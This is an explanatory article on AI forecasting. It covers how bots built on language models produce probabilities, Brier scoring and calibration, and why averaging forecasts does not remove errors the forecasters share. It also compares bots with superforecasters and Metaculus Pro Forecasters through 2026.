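# Do AI forecasts share the errors of the news and text they learn from?

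## What does it mean for AI forecasts to be wrong in the same way?

AI forecasting is the use of large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to put probabilities on future events, such as whether a bill will pass, a ceasefire will hold or a company will sell shares. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) classes it as judgmental forecasting, which weighs news reports, documents and past experience, rather than statistical forecasting, which fits a mathematical model to tables of numbers. Many different developers build these systems, but the models are trained on much the same public text, and the systems search much the same news and can often look up what human forecasters think. If those sources are skewed about an event, many forecasts can be wrong in the same direction, and averaging them won't remove the shared error.

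### From question to probability

In early 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus ran a tournament for 173 bots, programs that answer forecasting questions without human help. One typical question in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* was whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would file an S-1 before March 15, 2026. A company files an S-1, a registration document, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The answer was no, because OpenAI did not file its paperwork until June, when it filed confidentially, according to Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026).

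Metaculus entered 65 bots of its own, which are simple enough to follow from start to finish. Each starts with a language model and what that model learned in training. For the S-1 question, that would include what OpenAI is, how an IPO works, roughly how long companies take to complete one, and some sense of how often corporate plans are delayed. This knowledge ends at the date the training text ends. Forecasts tend to get worse as that text ages, so Metaculus's standing leaderboard counts only forecasts made within a year of a model's first forecast.

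The bot searches the news to catch up with events, a step known as retrieval. Most of Metaculus's bots use a search service called AskNews. A search in February 2026 could have turned up the Fortune article *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance* (Nolan, 2026). It described OpenAI as holding informal talks with Wall Street banks, hiring finance executives and aiming to list in the fourth quarter, perhaps to go public before its rival Anthropic. Those details came from a single Wall Street Journal report.

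The bot then puts a summary of the news into a prompt of about 30 lines, along with the question, some background, the exact conditions for a Yes and today's date. The prompt instructs the model to act as a professional forecaster at a job interview. Before answering, the model has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one way to get a No and one way to get a Yes. The prompt then adds that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, which was No in this case, with a few weeks to go and no filing. The model ends its answer with a probability. The bot runs the prompt five times, combines the five answers and submits the result.

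Other systems do more at each step. The AIA Forecaster, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs several agents (copies of a model that can run searches and act on the results). Each agent chooses its next search based on what its last search found, and returns a probability with its reasoning. A supervisor agent looks for points where the agents disagree, runs more searches to settle them, and produces a single probability. A formula called Platt scaling then adjusts that probability, usually moving it further from 50%.

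*On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?*, published by the forecasting company FutureSearch, is a clear example of the reading step. FutureSearch started from the filing rules, which made any date before about November 18, 2026 unrealistic. Press reports pointed to Thanksgiving week. Among 22 large US IPOs since 2019, the median wait between public filing and pricing was 27.5 days, which gave November 22. The forecast was a spread of dates with its middle at November 24 and a tail into February. Only the 27.5 days is a base rate, a figure for how similar cases went in the past, while the Thanksgiving date depends on what reporters had heard.

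### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated test of AI forecasting, defines it as (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The table below scores invented forecasts on five real questions. Three of the questions come from Metaculus tournaments. A fourth, *Will shares of Anthropic trade publicly before 1 January 2027?* (2025), comes from Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site. The fifth, on which company would list first, comes from FutureSearch's *Anthropic and OpenAI IPO Dates and Valuations* (2026). Anthropic began trading on November 19, 2026, which settles two of the five questions.

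| Question | Forecast | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI files an S-1 before March 15, 2026 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Anthropic is a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Anthropic shares trade publicly before 2027 | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Anthropic lists before OpenAI | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Elon Musk attends the 2025 Super Bowl | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.55, so the Brier score is 0.11. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If this forecaster had put 90% on the OpenAI filing instead of 20%, that row's squared gap would have been 0.81 and the Brier score would have risen to 0.264, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

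Calibration is a different property. A forecaster is well calibrated if, of all the events given 70%, about 70% happen, and likewise at every other level. It takes many questions to check, since a single event either happens or doesn't. The two ideas meet in a short formula. Take all the questions that received the same forecast f, and let r be the share of them that came true. Their average Brier score is

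(f − r)² + r(1 − r).

The term (f − r)² is the penalty for poor calibration, and it is zero when the forecast matches the frequency. The term r(1 − r) is the uncertainty left inside the group. It shrinks only if the forecaster gets better at sorting likely and unlikely events into different groups, a skill called discrimination.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without discriminating between events that will happen and events that won't. About 70% of questions on Metaculus's main feed resolve to No. Someone who answered 30% to every one of them would be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.21, but their forecasts wouldn't show which events were more likely. Out of 100 such questions, another forecaster might give 90% to 20, of which 18 come true, and 15% to the other 80, of which 12 come true. That forecaster would also be perfectly calibrated, but would get a better score of 0.12.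 When Metaculus compared its top bot with expert humans at the end of 2024, it found both well calibrated and traced the difference in accuracy to discrimination.

### Errors that cancel on paper

Good calibration overall can also hide large errors on particular topics. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to each of 100 events, 50 on one topic and 50 on another. On the first topic, 20 events happen (40%), and on the second, 40 happen (80%). In total, 60 of the 100 events happen, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated despite being 20 points too high on the first topic and 20 points too low on the second. These errors worsen the Brier score, which is 0.24, whereas forecasts of 40% and 80% would have scored 0.20. But the overall score isn't enough to tell that the forecaster made opposite errors on the two topics.

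This matters for shared errors because a slant in the public record is likely to affect particular topics. For instance, news about planned share sales comes largely from people with an interest in the sale, and there is no reason to expect the same slant in news about hurricanes. A mismatch that runs in a consistent direction, overall or on one kind of question, is a systematic miscalibration. An overall check can completely miss a miscalibration that is limited to one kind of question.

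The obvious remedy is to check each topic separately, but that leaves few questions per topic. The spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions across 17 subject categories, and a little over half were yes-or-no questions. That makes about ten yes-or-no questions per category, and fewer at any given probability, which is too few to show whether someone's 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time.

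### Whose error is it?

If a bot's forecast on the earlier S-1 question had been 70% for a filing by mid-March, that number could have been wrong in several ways.

The bot may have made a one-off mistake, such as confusing filing by March with listing by December. Alur and colleagues found that single runs of a forecasting model are unstable, and they attribute this to runs missing a key fact, relying too heavily on a wrong base rate, or producing an outlier by chance. This is private error, which another run or another model probably won't repeat.

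Models share other errors that human forecasters needn't have. Alur and colleagues describe a tendency to hedge towards 50%, so that a model gives about 60% to an event that deserves 85%. They suspect this comes from the training stage in which developers tune a model on people's ratings of its answers. If most models go through a similar stage, most will hedge, and their errors will be in the same direction across many questions.

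Or nearly everyone may have thought 70% was right. If the Journal's report persuaded reporters, traders and amateur forecasters that a filing was close, a bot reading their output would have good reason to agree. A consensus error is one shared by most of the people who write about or forecast a question. It is the hardest kind to notice beforehand, because the bot's forecast matches the human crowd's and so seems more reliable.

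People can also share an error that models don't make. Metaculus's expert forecasters gave a 78% chance that Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, while the bots gave 20%. He didn't go. Metaculus thought the experts had relied too much on his attendance in the two previous years and his ties to Donald Trump, while the bots stuck with the status quo.

Evidence of shared error in any of these cases has to come from many questions with clear outcomes. One question proves little, since events given a 20% chance should happen a fifth of the time. It can also be unclear whether a forecast was wrong. Before Anthropic's listing, the valuation investors were discussing had fallen from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, and FutureSearch forecast a first-day value of $1.81 trillion. Counting only outstanding shares, the actual value was $1.28 trillion, so both the forecast and the investors'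 figures appear too high. Counting shares the company may still have to issue (the fully diluted value), it was about $1.76 trillion, which removes much of the apparent error.

### Three channels

An error can pass from the shared environment into many forecasts by three routes.

Training text is the earliest source of shared error and the hardest to inspect. Competing companies train their models on much of the same public writing, including decades of predictions. If that writing overestimates the chance of dramatic change, for example, a model may start a forecast with the same bias before it searches for any information.

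Retrieved news is easier to trace. Most of Metaculus's own bots get their news from AskNews. The winner of the spring tournament used AskNews alongside other search tools, and the highest-placed bot with public code used it too. Even bots that search in different places may find the same story under several outlets' names. Reports are independent only if each has its own first-hand basis, and Nolan's article and the Journal's share one origin. People can run into the same problem. The background text on Good Judgment Open's Anthropic question relies on a Financial Times report but links to CNBC and Reuters for it, so readers see three respected names for one piece of reporting.

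Visible crowd forecasts are the most direct route to shared errors, because a forecaster can copy someone else's probability unchanged. Some systems search for them, such as the one described in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026). It looks for existing forecasts as well as causes, writes three estimates from three differently slanted prompts, averages them, criticises the average and then settles on a number. In some of their tests, Karger and colleagues gave models the crowd's current forecast along with the question. Forecasters can often come across crowd forecasts without looking for them. For example, the page of a long-closed Metaculus question, *Before October 1, 2024, will OpenAI announce on the news section*, carried live forecasts on related questions, including an 87% chance that OpenAI would file an S-1 before 2027.

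The routes also influence one another. Crowd forecasts are based partly on the news, so a bot that reads the Journal's story and then the crowd's reaction to it may count the same evidence twice.

### The people on the other side of the comparison

Researchers compare AI forecasts with several groups of humans, who differ a good deal in skill and in what they get to see.

The general public has the least practice at forecasting. For ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 people through Facebook advertisements and the survey site Prolific, gave each person 20 questions and an hour to answer them, and took the median answer to each question.

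The community prediction is the median of Metaculus users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Anyone can sign up, so the users include both beginners and devoted hobbyists. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that the community prediction is not a prediction market. On a prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability.

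Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench had 39 of them, working over nine days. From about halfway through, they could read one another's forecasts and arguments. Pro Forecasters are Metaculus's equivalent, selected for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. Ten of them took part in the spring 2026 comparison. They had three days per question, compared with an hour and a half for the bots, and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. Metaculus hid those forecasts from the bots to prevent copying.

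Hiding the Pros' numbers closes one channel but leaves the other two open. The Pros and the bots could still read the same Fortune article. Karger and colleagues timed their survey so that people and models "faced the same information environment", which is the right design for finding out who forecasts better but a poor one for catching an error that both took from the news. Human forecasters, including Pros, also now use language models in their own work, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review, so when a bot and a Pro agree, the Pro may have got part of the answer from a model.

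## Why does averaging many forecasts not remove a shared error?

Averaging works because some people guess too high and others too low. If two forecasters put 50% and 70% on an event whose true probability is 60%, their errors cancel, but if both say 70%, the average is still 10 points too high. In most groups, errors are partly shared and partly specific to each forecaster, and a short calculation gives the amount that averaging can remove.

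Suppose each forecaster's error has variance s² and averages zero over many questions, and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all the pairs. With n forecasters, that means n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², counting each pair in both orders. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n²:

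[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

The private part, (1 − r)/n, shrinks towards zero as the group grows. The shared part, r, stays the same however many forecasters join.

The same result gives the effective number of forecasters, meaning the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally precise. Independent forecasters have r = 0, so the average of k of them has variance s²/k. Setting that equal to the expression above gives

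k = n / [1 + (n − 1)r],

which can never exceed 1/r.

| Error correlation r | 10 forecasters are worth | 100 are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the first ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and the next ninety add less than 0.2. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* for sources whose errors have a known joint distribution, mostly a multivariate normal one (a bell curve in several dimensions). The table covers only the simplest case, in which all forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of every pair are equally correlated. In a real group, one forecaster whose errors differ from everyone else's can be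 worth more than the table suggests.

Averaging also doesn't remove a shared bias, even when the forecasters' errors are uncorrelated. If every forecaster is too high by b on average, the mean squared error of the group's average is b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n], where n is the number of forecasters, s is the standard deviation of each forecaster's errors, and r is the correlation between those errors. If each forecaster is 10 percentage points too high on average and also has independent errors with a standard deviation of 15 points, one forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.0325. Averaging ten reduces it to about 0.012, but adding more can't bring it below 0.01. The correlation here is zero because correlation measures whether errors rise and fall together, and a constant bias doesn't vary, so checking only for correlated errors would miss the bias.

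Two forecasters' errors can also be highly correlated when neither has misjudged anything. Nobody can observe the right probability for a one-off event, so researchers usually measure errors against the outcome, 1 or 0. Suppose two forecasters both correctly give a 70% chance to each of a set of events, and 70% of those events happen. Both forecasts are 0.3 too low each time the answer is Yes and 0.7 too high each time it is No, so the correlation between their errors is 1. This correlation correctly indicates that averaging the two forecasts is pointless, but it is not evidence that the forecasters share a misconception.

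### When everyone has the same evidence

The classic argument for trusting large groups is the Condorcet jury theorem. It assumes that jurors vote independently and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. The chance that the majority is right then approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority in a jury of nine is right about 90% of the time, and in a jury of 25 about 98%.

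Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, objected that jurors all see the same evidence in court rather than each getting their own view of the crime. That evidence may be misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene. In their model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. They assume that jurors interpret a given body of evidence independently, and that each is more likely than not to reach the verdict the best possible interpreter would reach. As the jury grows, the majority becomes more and more likely to reach that verdict. But the verdict is wrong if the evidence is misleading, so the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

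Suppose a jury's only evidence is one report that points to the correct verdict 70% of the time, and each juror has an 80% chance of reading it correctly. A single juror is right 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8, plus 0.3 × 0.2 for lucky misreadings of a misleading report). A majority vote is right 69% of the time with nine jurors and 70% with nine million. Earlier models allowed for other kinds of dependence, such as jurors following an opinion leader. Dietrich and List note that in those models a jury's accuracy still approaches certainty as the jury grows, though more slowly, as long as the votes are not too highly correlated.

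In this model, agreement is also weaker evidence when jurors rely on the same source. Suppose guilt and innocence start out equally likely. If nine independent jurors, each right 70% of the time, all vote guilty, the odds of guilt are about 2,000 to 1. If the jurors all rely on one report that is right 70% of the time, a unanimous vote can't raise the probability of guilt above 70%, even with ten million jurors. Ten bots that agree after reading the same news story are much more like the second jury.

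Jurors have to vote one way or the other, but forecasters can express doubt by giving a probability. Suppose they all read a report that is right 70% of the time. If they all say 70%, their forecasts are perfectly calibrated, though the evidence still limits their accuracy. If they trust the report too much and all say 90%, the average is also 90%, so averaging leaves the 20-point error in place.

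### How an average overcounts public information

Most forecasters have some information that everyone has and a little that others don't. In that case, a plain average of their forecasts can go wrong even if each forecaster makes the best possible use of what they have seen.

*Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem* (Peker, 2022) describes experiments in which everyone saw the same ten flips of a biased coin and some people saw ten more of their own. Suppose such a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the ten public flips happen to give eight heads. Ten forecasters each see the public flips plus ten private ones, and the 100 private flips give 60 heads. If each forecaster reports the share of heads in the 20 flips they saw, their reports average 70%. Someone who saw all 110 flips would count 68 heads and report 62%.

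The gap arises because the average counts each public flip ten times, once for each forecaster, but each private flip only once. This gives (10 × 8 + 60) / 200 = 70%. Even with a thousand forecasters and heads on 60% of their private flips, the average is still 70%, while pooling all the flips would give almost exactly 60%.

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, set out the general version. Let the public information s be worth m observations, and let each forecaster's private information be worth ℓ observations. A forecaster who combines them correctly puts a weight of w = ℓ/(m + ℓ) on the private part. If t is the average of the private signals, the two ways of combining n forecasters are

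plain average: (1 − w)s + wt

best combination: (ms + nℓt) / (m + nℓ).

As n grows, the best combination puts nearly all its weight on t, because the number of private observations grows while the number of public ones stays the same. The plain average keeps the same weight on s however large n gets. The derivation assumes that forecasters start from a common view, apply Bayes' rule correctly and receive independent, unbiased private signals.

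When only a share p of a group has private information, Peker gives the expected error of the average, for a given s, as (1 − pw)(s − θ), where θ is the true value. In the coin example, everyone has private flips and w is one half, so half of the 20-point error in the public flips remains. If only half the forecasters had private flips, 15 points would remain. Dropping those without private flips would reduce the error only to 10 points, because the rest also use the public flips.

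In this model, the correlation between forecasters' errors is m/(m + ℓ), which is 0.5 when each forecaster sees ten public and ten private flips. By the earlier formula, the ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Each has seen 20 flips, so their average is about as precise as an estimate from 36 flips, even though they have seen 110 different flips between them.

Accounting researchers have studied this problem in forecasts of company earnings. In *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001) showed mathematically that the average of analysts' forecasts puts too much weight on information all the analysts have. They proposed correcting the average by adding a positive multiple of its latest change.

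Da and Huang (2015), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, tracked how much public information users of Estimize, an earnings forecasting site, viewed before making a prediction. The more they viewed, the less weight they put on their private information. Their individual forecasts got better, but the consensus forecast got worse because it contained less private information. A change that improves every forecaster can therefore make the average worse. This matters for anyone who improves bots one at a time and then combines them.

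Palley and Soll suggested a remedy called pivoting. Each person gives a forecast and also guesses the average of everyone else's forecasts. In the coin example, forecasters can't see each other's private flips, so their best guess about those flips is their own estimate of the coin. They therefore expect the others' forecasts to be closer to the public 80% than their own. Their guesses average 75%, while their forecasts average 70%. We can tell from this 5-point gap that the private flips suggest a lower figure than the public evidence does. The simplest version of pivoting lowers the average forecast by the size of the gap, from 70% to 65%.

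Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, recommends moving it by two gaps, which in this case gives 60%. He proved that, for large crowds that fit the model, two is the largest multiple that never does worse in expectation than the plain average. The double correction beat the plain average on all twelve existing datasets he tested, which included calorie counts, grocery prices and trivia, though two of the differences were not statistically significant. The gain varied a lot. In a coin experiment with both informed and uninformed participants, the typical error fell from 12.8 to 9.4 points. For the last 16 teams in the US college basketball tournament, it fell only from 0.436 to 0.423 on a scale from 0 to 1.

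Pivoting works only if forecasters have private information. If they have all seen only the public flips, they each say 80% and expect everyone else to say 80%. There is no gap between the two numbers to correct for, so the group's forecast stays 20 points too high.

### When to push an average towards 0 or 1

Private information also affects how confident an average should be. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example with two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. Each sees one flip, which comes up heads. The two-headed coin always lands heads and the fair coin does so half the time, so each forecaster correctly says 2/3.

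If both forecasters saw the same flip, the right combined answer is still 2/3. If they saw different flips, there are two pieces of evidence and the right answer is 4/5. The two forecasts and their average are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether the average is correct or too cautious.

Extremizing means pushing an average forecast towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. One method is to raise the odds to a power. Squaring odds of 2 to 1 gives 4 to 1, or 80%, which is exactly right if two people saw different flips. If they saw the same flip, squaring counts one piece of evidence twice. Events forecast at 80% would then happen only 67% of the time, and the expected Brier score would rise from 0.222 to 0.24.

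Satopää and colleagues turn this into a general model. They treat all the information that settles a question as a pool of tiny positive and negative pieces. The event happens if the total is positive, and each forecaster sees the sum of some subset. In the symmetrical version, each forecaster holds a fraction δ of the pool and any two forecasters share a proportion λ of what they hold. The correct amount of extremizing then depends on

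γ = n / [1 + (n − 1)λ],

which has the same form as the effective number of forecasters, with overlapping information in place of correlated errors. On the probit scale, which converts probabilities into distances on a bell curve, the best combined forecast is the average multiplied by γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − δγ). The table applies this to ten forecasters who each hold a tenth of the pool and whose average forecast on that scale corresponds to 60%.

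| Overlap between any two forecasters | γ | Best combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 97% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 69% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 61% |
| 100% | 1 | 60% |

When ten people each lean slightly towards Yes, their forecasts together are nearly conclusive if they rely on mostly different information. If they rely on almost entirely the same information, the ten forecasts are barely more informative than one. Moving the average further towards Yes would therefore suit the first group but make the second group's forecast far too confident.

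On 123 questions with forecasts from 44 superforecasters, the method got a Brier score of 0.123, a modest improvement on the plain average's 0.132. Satopää and colleagues note that the average of a superforecaster team's forecasts often needs little or no extremizing. Team members know a lot and share it, so each forecast already reflects most of what the group knows.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why an average forecast may need to be moved away from 50%. First, forecasters allow for information they lack, even though other members of the group may have it. Second, random mistakes pull the average towards the middle of the scale, because if the right forecast is 97%, a forecaster can be 30 points too low but at most 3 points too high. Taking the median avoids this second effect. Language models may add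 a third reason if each one hedges towards 50%, as Alur and colleagues suspect. Moving their average away from 50% can then be right even if the models have identical information, but the adjustment corrects the hedging in each forecast rather than combining evidence.

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) defines extremizing as moving a forecast away from the average outcome, which needn't be 50%. If 30% of a set of questions resolve to Yes, a forecast of 40% is mild evidence for Yes and should be moved up, but a formula centered on 50% would move it down. Sometimes the average forecast is already too extreme and needs to be made less extreme, which *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) calls anti-extremizing.

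For the biased coin described earlier, extremizing and pivoting move the average forecast in opposite directions. The average was 70% and the true probability was 60%. Extremizing by squaring the odds raises the 70% to 84%, because the formula doesn't depend on how the forecasters arrived at their average. Pivoting lowers the 70%, because the forecasters' guesses about one another show that public information is keeping the average too high. In Palley and Soll's own coin experiments, pivoting helped most when the coin was close to fair, whereas in theory extremizing should help most when the true probability is near 0 or 1.

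The model's central assumption is that every forecaster is calibrated. Satopää and colleagues chose this assumption to study noise separately from bias, but it excludes the kind of error that a slanted public record would cause. Suppose slanted coverage leads a group to give 65% to events that happen 40% of the time. Pushing that forecast away from 50% by squaring the odds turns it into about 78% and more than doubles the penalty for poor calibration, from 0.06 to 0.14. Whether to push an average away from 50% depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps and whether the part they share is biased in one direction, and the forecasts on a single question aren't enough to determine either.

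## How do AI forecasts compare with crowds, markets and expert forecasters?

Scores over hundreds of resolved questions can show who forecasts more accurately, though a single question can't reveal whether a group's shared information is misleading it. Most of these scores come from two long-running comparisons. ForecastBench ranks AI systems against superforecasters, and Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments compare bots with Pro Forecasters. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems were roughly level with the best humans in both. That accuracy doesn't make them an independent second opinion, because many ForecastBench questions come with the crowd's forecast and some systems copy it.

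### How ForecastBench scores forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) publishes 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public statistics. In one September 2025 round, these included whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later, and whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual. The other half are market questions, which FRI collects from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. For market questions, FRI's standard prompts for the main leaderboard include the platform's forecast, which is about ten days old by the time answers are due.

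Different forecasters answer different questions, so raw Brier scores would favor whoever got the easier set. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) describes a correction for difficulty. On market questions, FRI uses the market's squared error as the measure of difficulty and subtracts it from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that the superforecasters scored 0.083 on 57 resolved market questions and the market scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. A forecaster who scored 0.070 on easier questions, where the market scored 0.060, would have a better raw score than the superforecasters but a worse adjusted score, +0.010.

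Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI fits a model in which

squared error = difficulty of the question + skill level of the forecaster + noise.

The model can separate the first two terms because many forecasters' question sets overlap. But the superforecasters made their only forecasts in July 2024, and newer AI models haven't answered any of the same questions. Any comparison between the two must rely on older AI models that link one set of questions to the next, and each link adds uncertainty. The overall ranking gives equal weight to dataset and market questions.

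### From a clear gap to likely parity

In October 2025, superforecasters had the best Brier score, 0.081 (lower is better), and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the superforecasters' score was 68% lower than that baseline and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. The general public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year.

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, 2026) reports that the gap was 0.017 by January 2026. The trend pointed to parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Two outside entries tied for second place using very different methods. Elon Musk's company xAI gave a preview of its Grok 4.20 model the question and some search tools, then averaged eight answers. The startup Cassi broke each question into smaller ones, searched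 for recent news on them, collected forecasts from several models and had another model weigh the reasoning.

AI systems seem to have reached parity with superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) listed entries from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The test assumes that an AI system and the superforecasters are equally accurate, then calculates how often chance alone would put the AI at least as far behind as it was. This would happen 41% of the time for Cassi, 16% and 15% for xAI's two entries, and 14% for DeepMind's. None of these figures is low enough to rule out equal accuracy by the usual 5% standard.

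These results don't establish equal accuracy either, because the comparison is so noisy that it is hard to tell the forecasters apart. The superforecasters' market score comes from only 57 questions, and Dominus puts its 95% interval at −0.035 to −0.002. That is an uncertainty of about 0.017 either way, as large as the gap in January.

The July results also differed by type of question. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them by July on a preliminary list that covers only such questions. A language model should beat a busy human at looking up a data series and working out a base rate. Market questions require more judgment about one-off events, so it was more notable that Cassi also ranked above the superforecaster median on those. It was the first named AI system to do so.

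FRI cautioned that the extrapolation from 2024 gets less reliable with time, that rankings can shift as more questions resolve, and that the results are "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance". It also promised new superforecaster predictions for the fall of 2026. No results seem to have come out by early December, so ForecastBench's human comparison still relies on forecasts that 39 people made in July 2024.

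### Bots against Pros

FutureEval doesn't have the problem of an old human baseline, because the Pros and the bots answer the same questions in the same week. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, so that luck on the shared ones can't get a bot onto the team. It then takes the median of each team's forecasts for yes-or-no questions and calculates a head-to-head score,

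100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

using the probabilities each team gave to the outcome that occurred. If the bots say 60%, the Pros say 80% and the event happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.6/0.8), or −29. If it doesn't happen, the score is 100 × ln(0.4/0.2), or +69. Zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
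| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer score and a p-value of 0.935, from which the approximate interval was calculated. A score of −20 means that, on a typical question, the probability the bots gave to what happened was about 18% lower than the Pros'. A score of −1.25 means it was about 1% lower.

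The bots made no visible progress in the first four seasons, and in Q2 2025 Metaculus reported the Pros' widest lead yet (p = 0.00001). By spring 2026 the gap had almost closed, but the series has no results in between, so it's unclear when the improvement came or whether it came all at once. The further change from spring to summer was not statistically significant (p = 0.784).

The Pros have still won every season, though only narrowly in the last two. In spring they had the better forecast on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

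In spring, the Pros led the bots by more as individuals than as a team. Nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot. The ten Pros averaged 22.6 peer points, a measure of how far a forecaster beats everyone else on the same questions, while the six team bots in the top 20 averaged 18.0. That gap of 4.6 points compares with 1.25 between the teams. Some bots missed questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than the Pros. That would make sense if the Pros had less private error left to cancel because they had read one another's forecasts and comments. By summer, only four Pros beat every bot, and bots took four of the top ten places.

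### The Metaculus Cup, and the claim that AI has caught up

The Metaculus Cup is an open seasonal contest with about fifty questions. Humans came first and second in the spring 2026 Cup, and a bot from the startup Preseen came third, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). On August 20, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports those standings and describes such contests as exhibitions rather than strict head-to-head tests. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. The fall Cup runs until January 1, 2027.

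With only fifty questions, luck can affect the rankings a lot, and the competitors vary widely. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots placed 33rd against 1,130 humans, in the top 3%. But *AI Forecasting in 2026* also compares it with the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and 33rd out of 54 is slightly below the middle. By the same measure, the simple bots finished 37th of 51 and 23rd of 42 in the two previous Cups. So an off-the-shelf model with a news search is about as good as a committed hobbyist, and the top bots are specialized systems.

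In July, Alexander called the contest a statistical dead heat. By November, Alexander (2026) had gone further, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Cup. "Equal" fits the results well, but "beat" depends on either a Cup with a few dozen questions or one type of ForecastBench question. No team of bots has yet outscored the Pros over a season.

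### Why tests on past events flatter AI

All of these contests use questions that are still open when the forecasts come in, so scoring them means waiting for the outcomes. Many developers prefer to test a system on events that have already happened, asking it to forecast as if it were some earlier date. This risks temporal leakage, in which information from after that date reaches the model.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe several ways later information can leak into a test. A model's training data may include text from after its official cutoff date. A search engine with a date filter can still return a page that someone updated after that date, and may rank old articles partly by how relevant they turned out to be. The choice of questions can also give the answer away. If a 2026 test used only resolved questions and included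 ForecastBench's Mars question, the answer would have to be Yes, because a No can't be final before 2030.

Even a little leakage can make a model look noticeably more accurate than it is. A model with a true score of 0.101 would match the superforecasters' 0.081 if it already knew the answers to a fifth of the questions, assuming those were of average difficulty.

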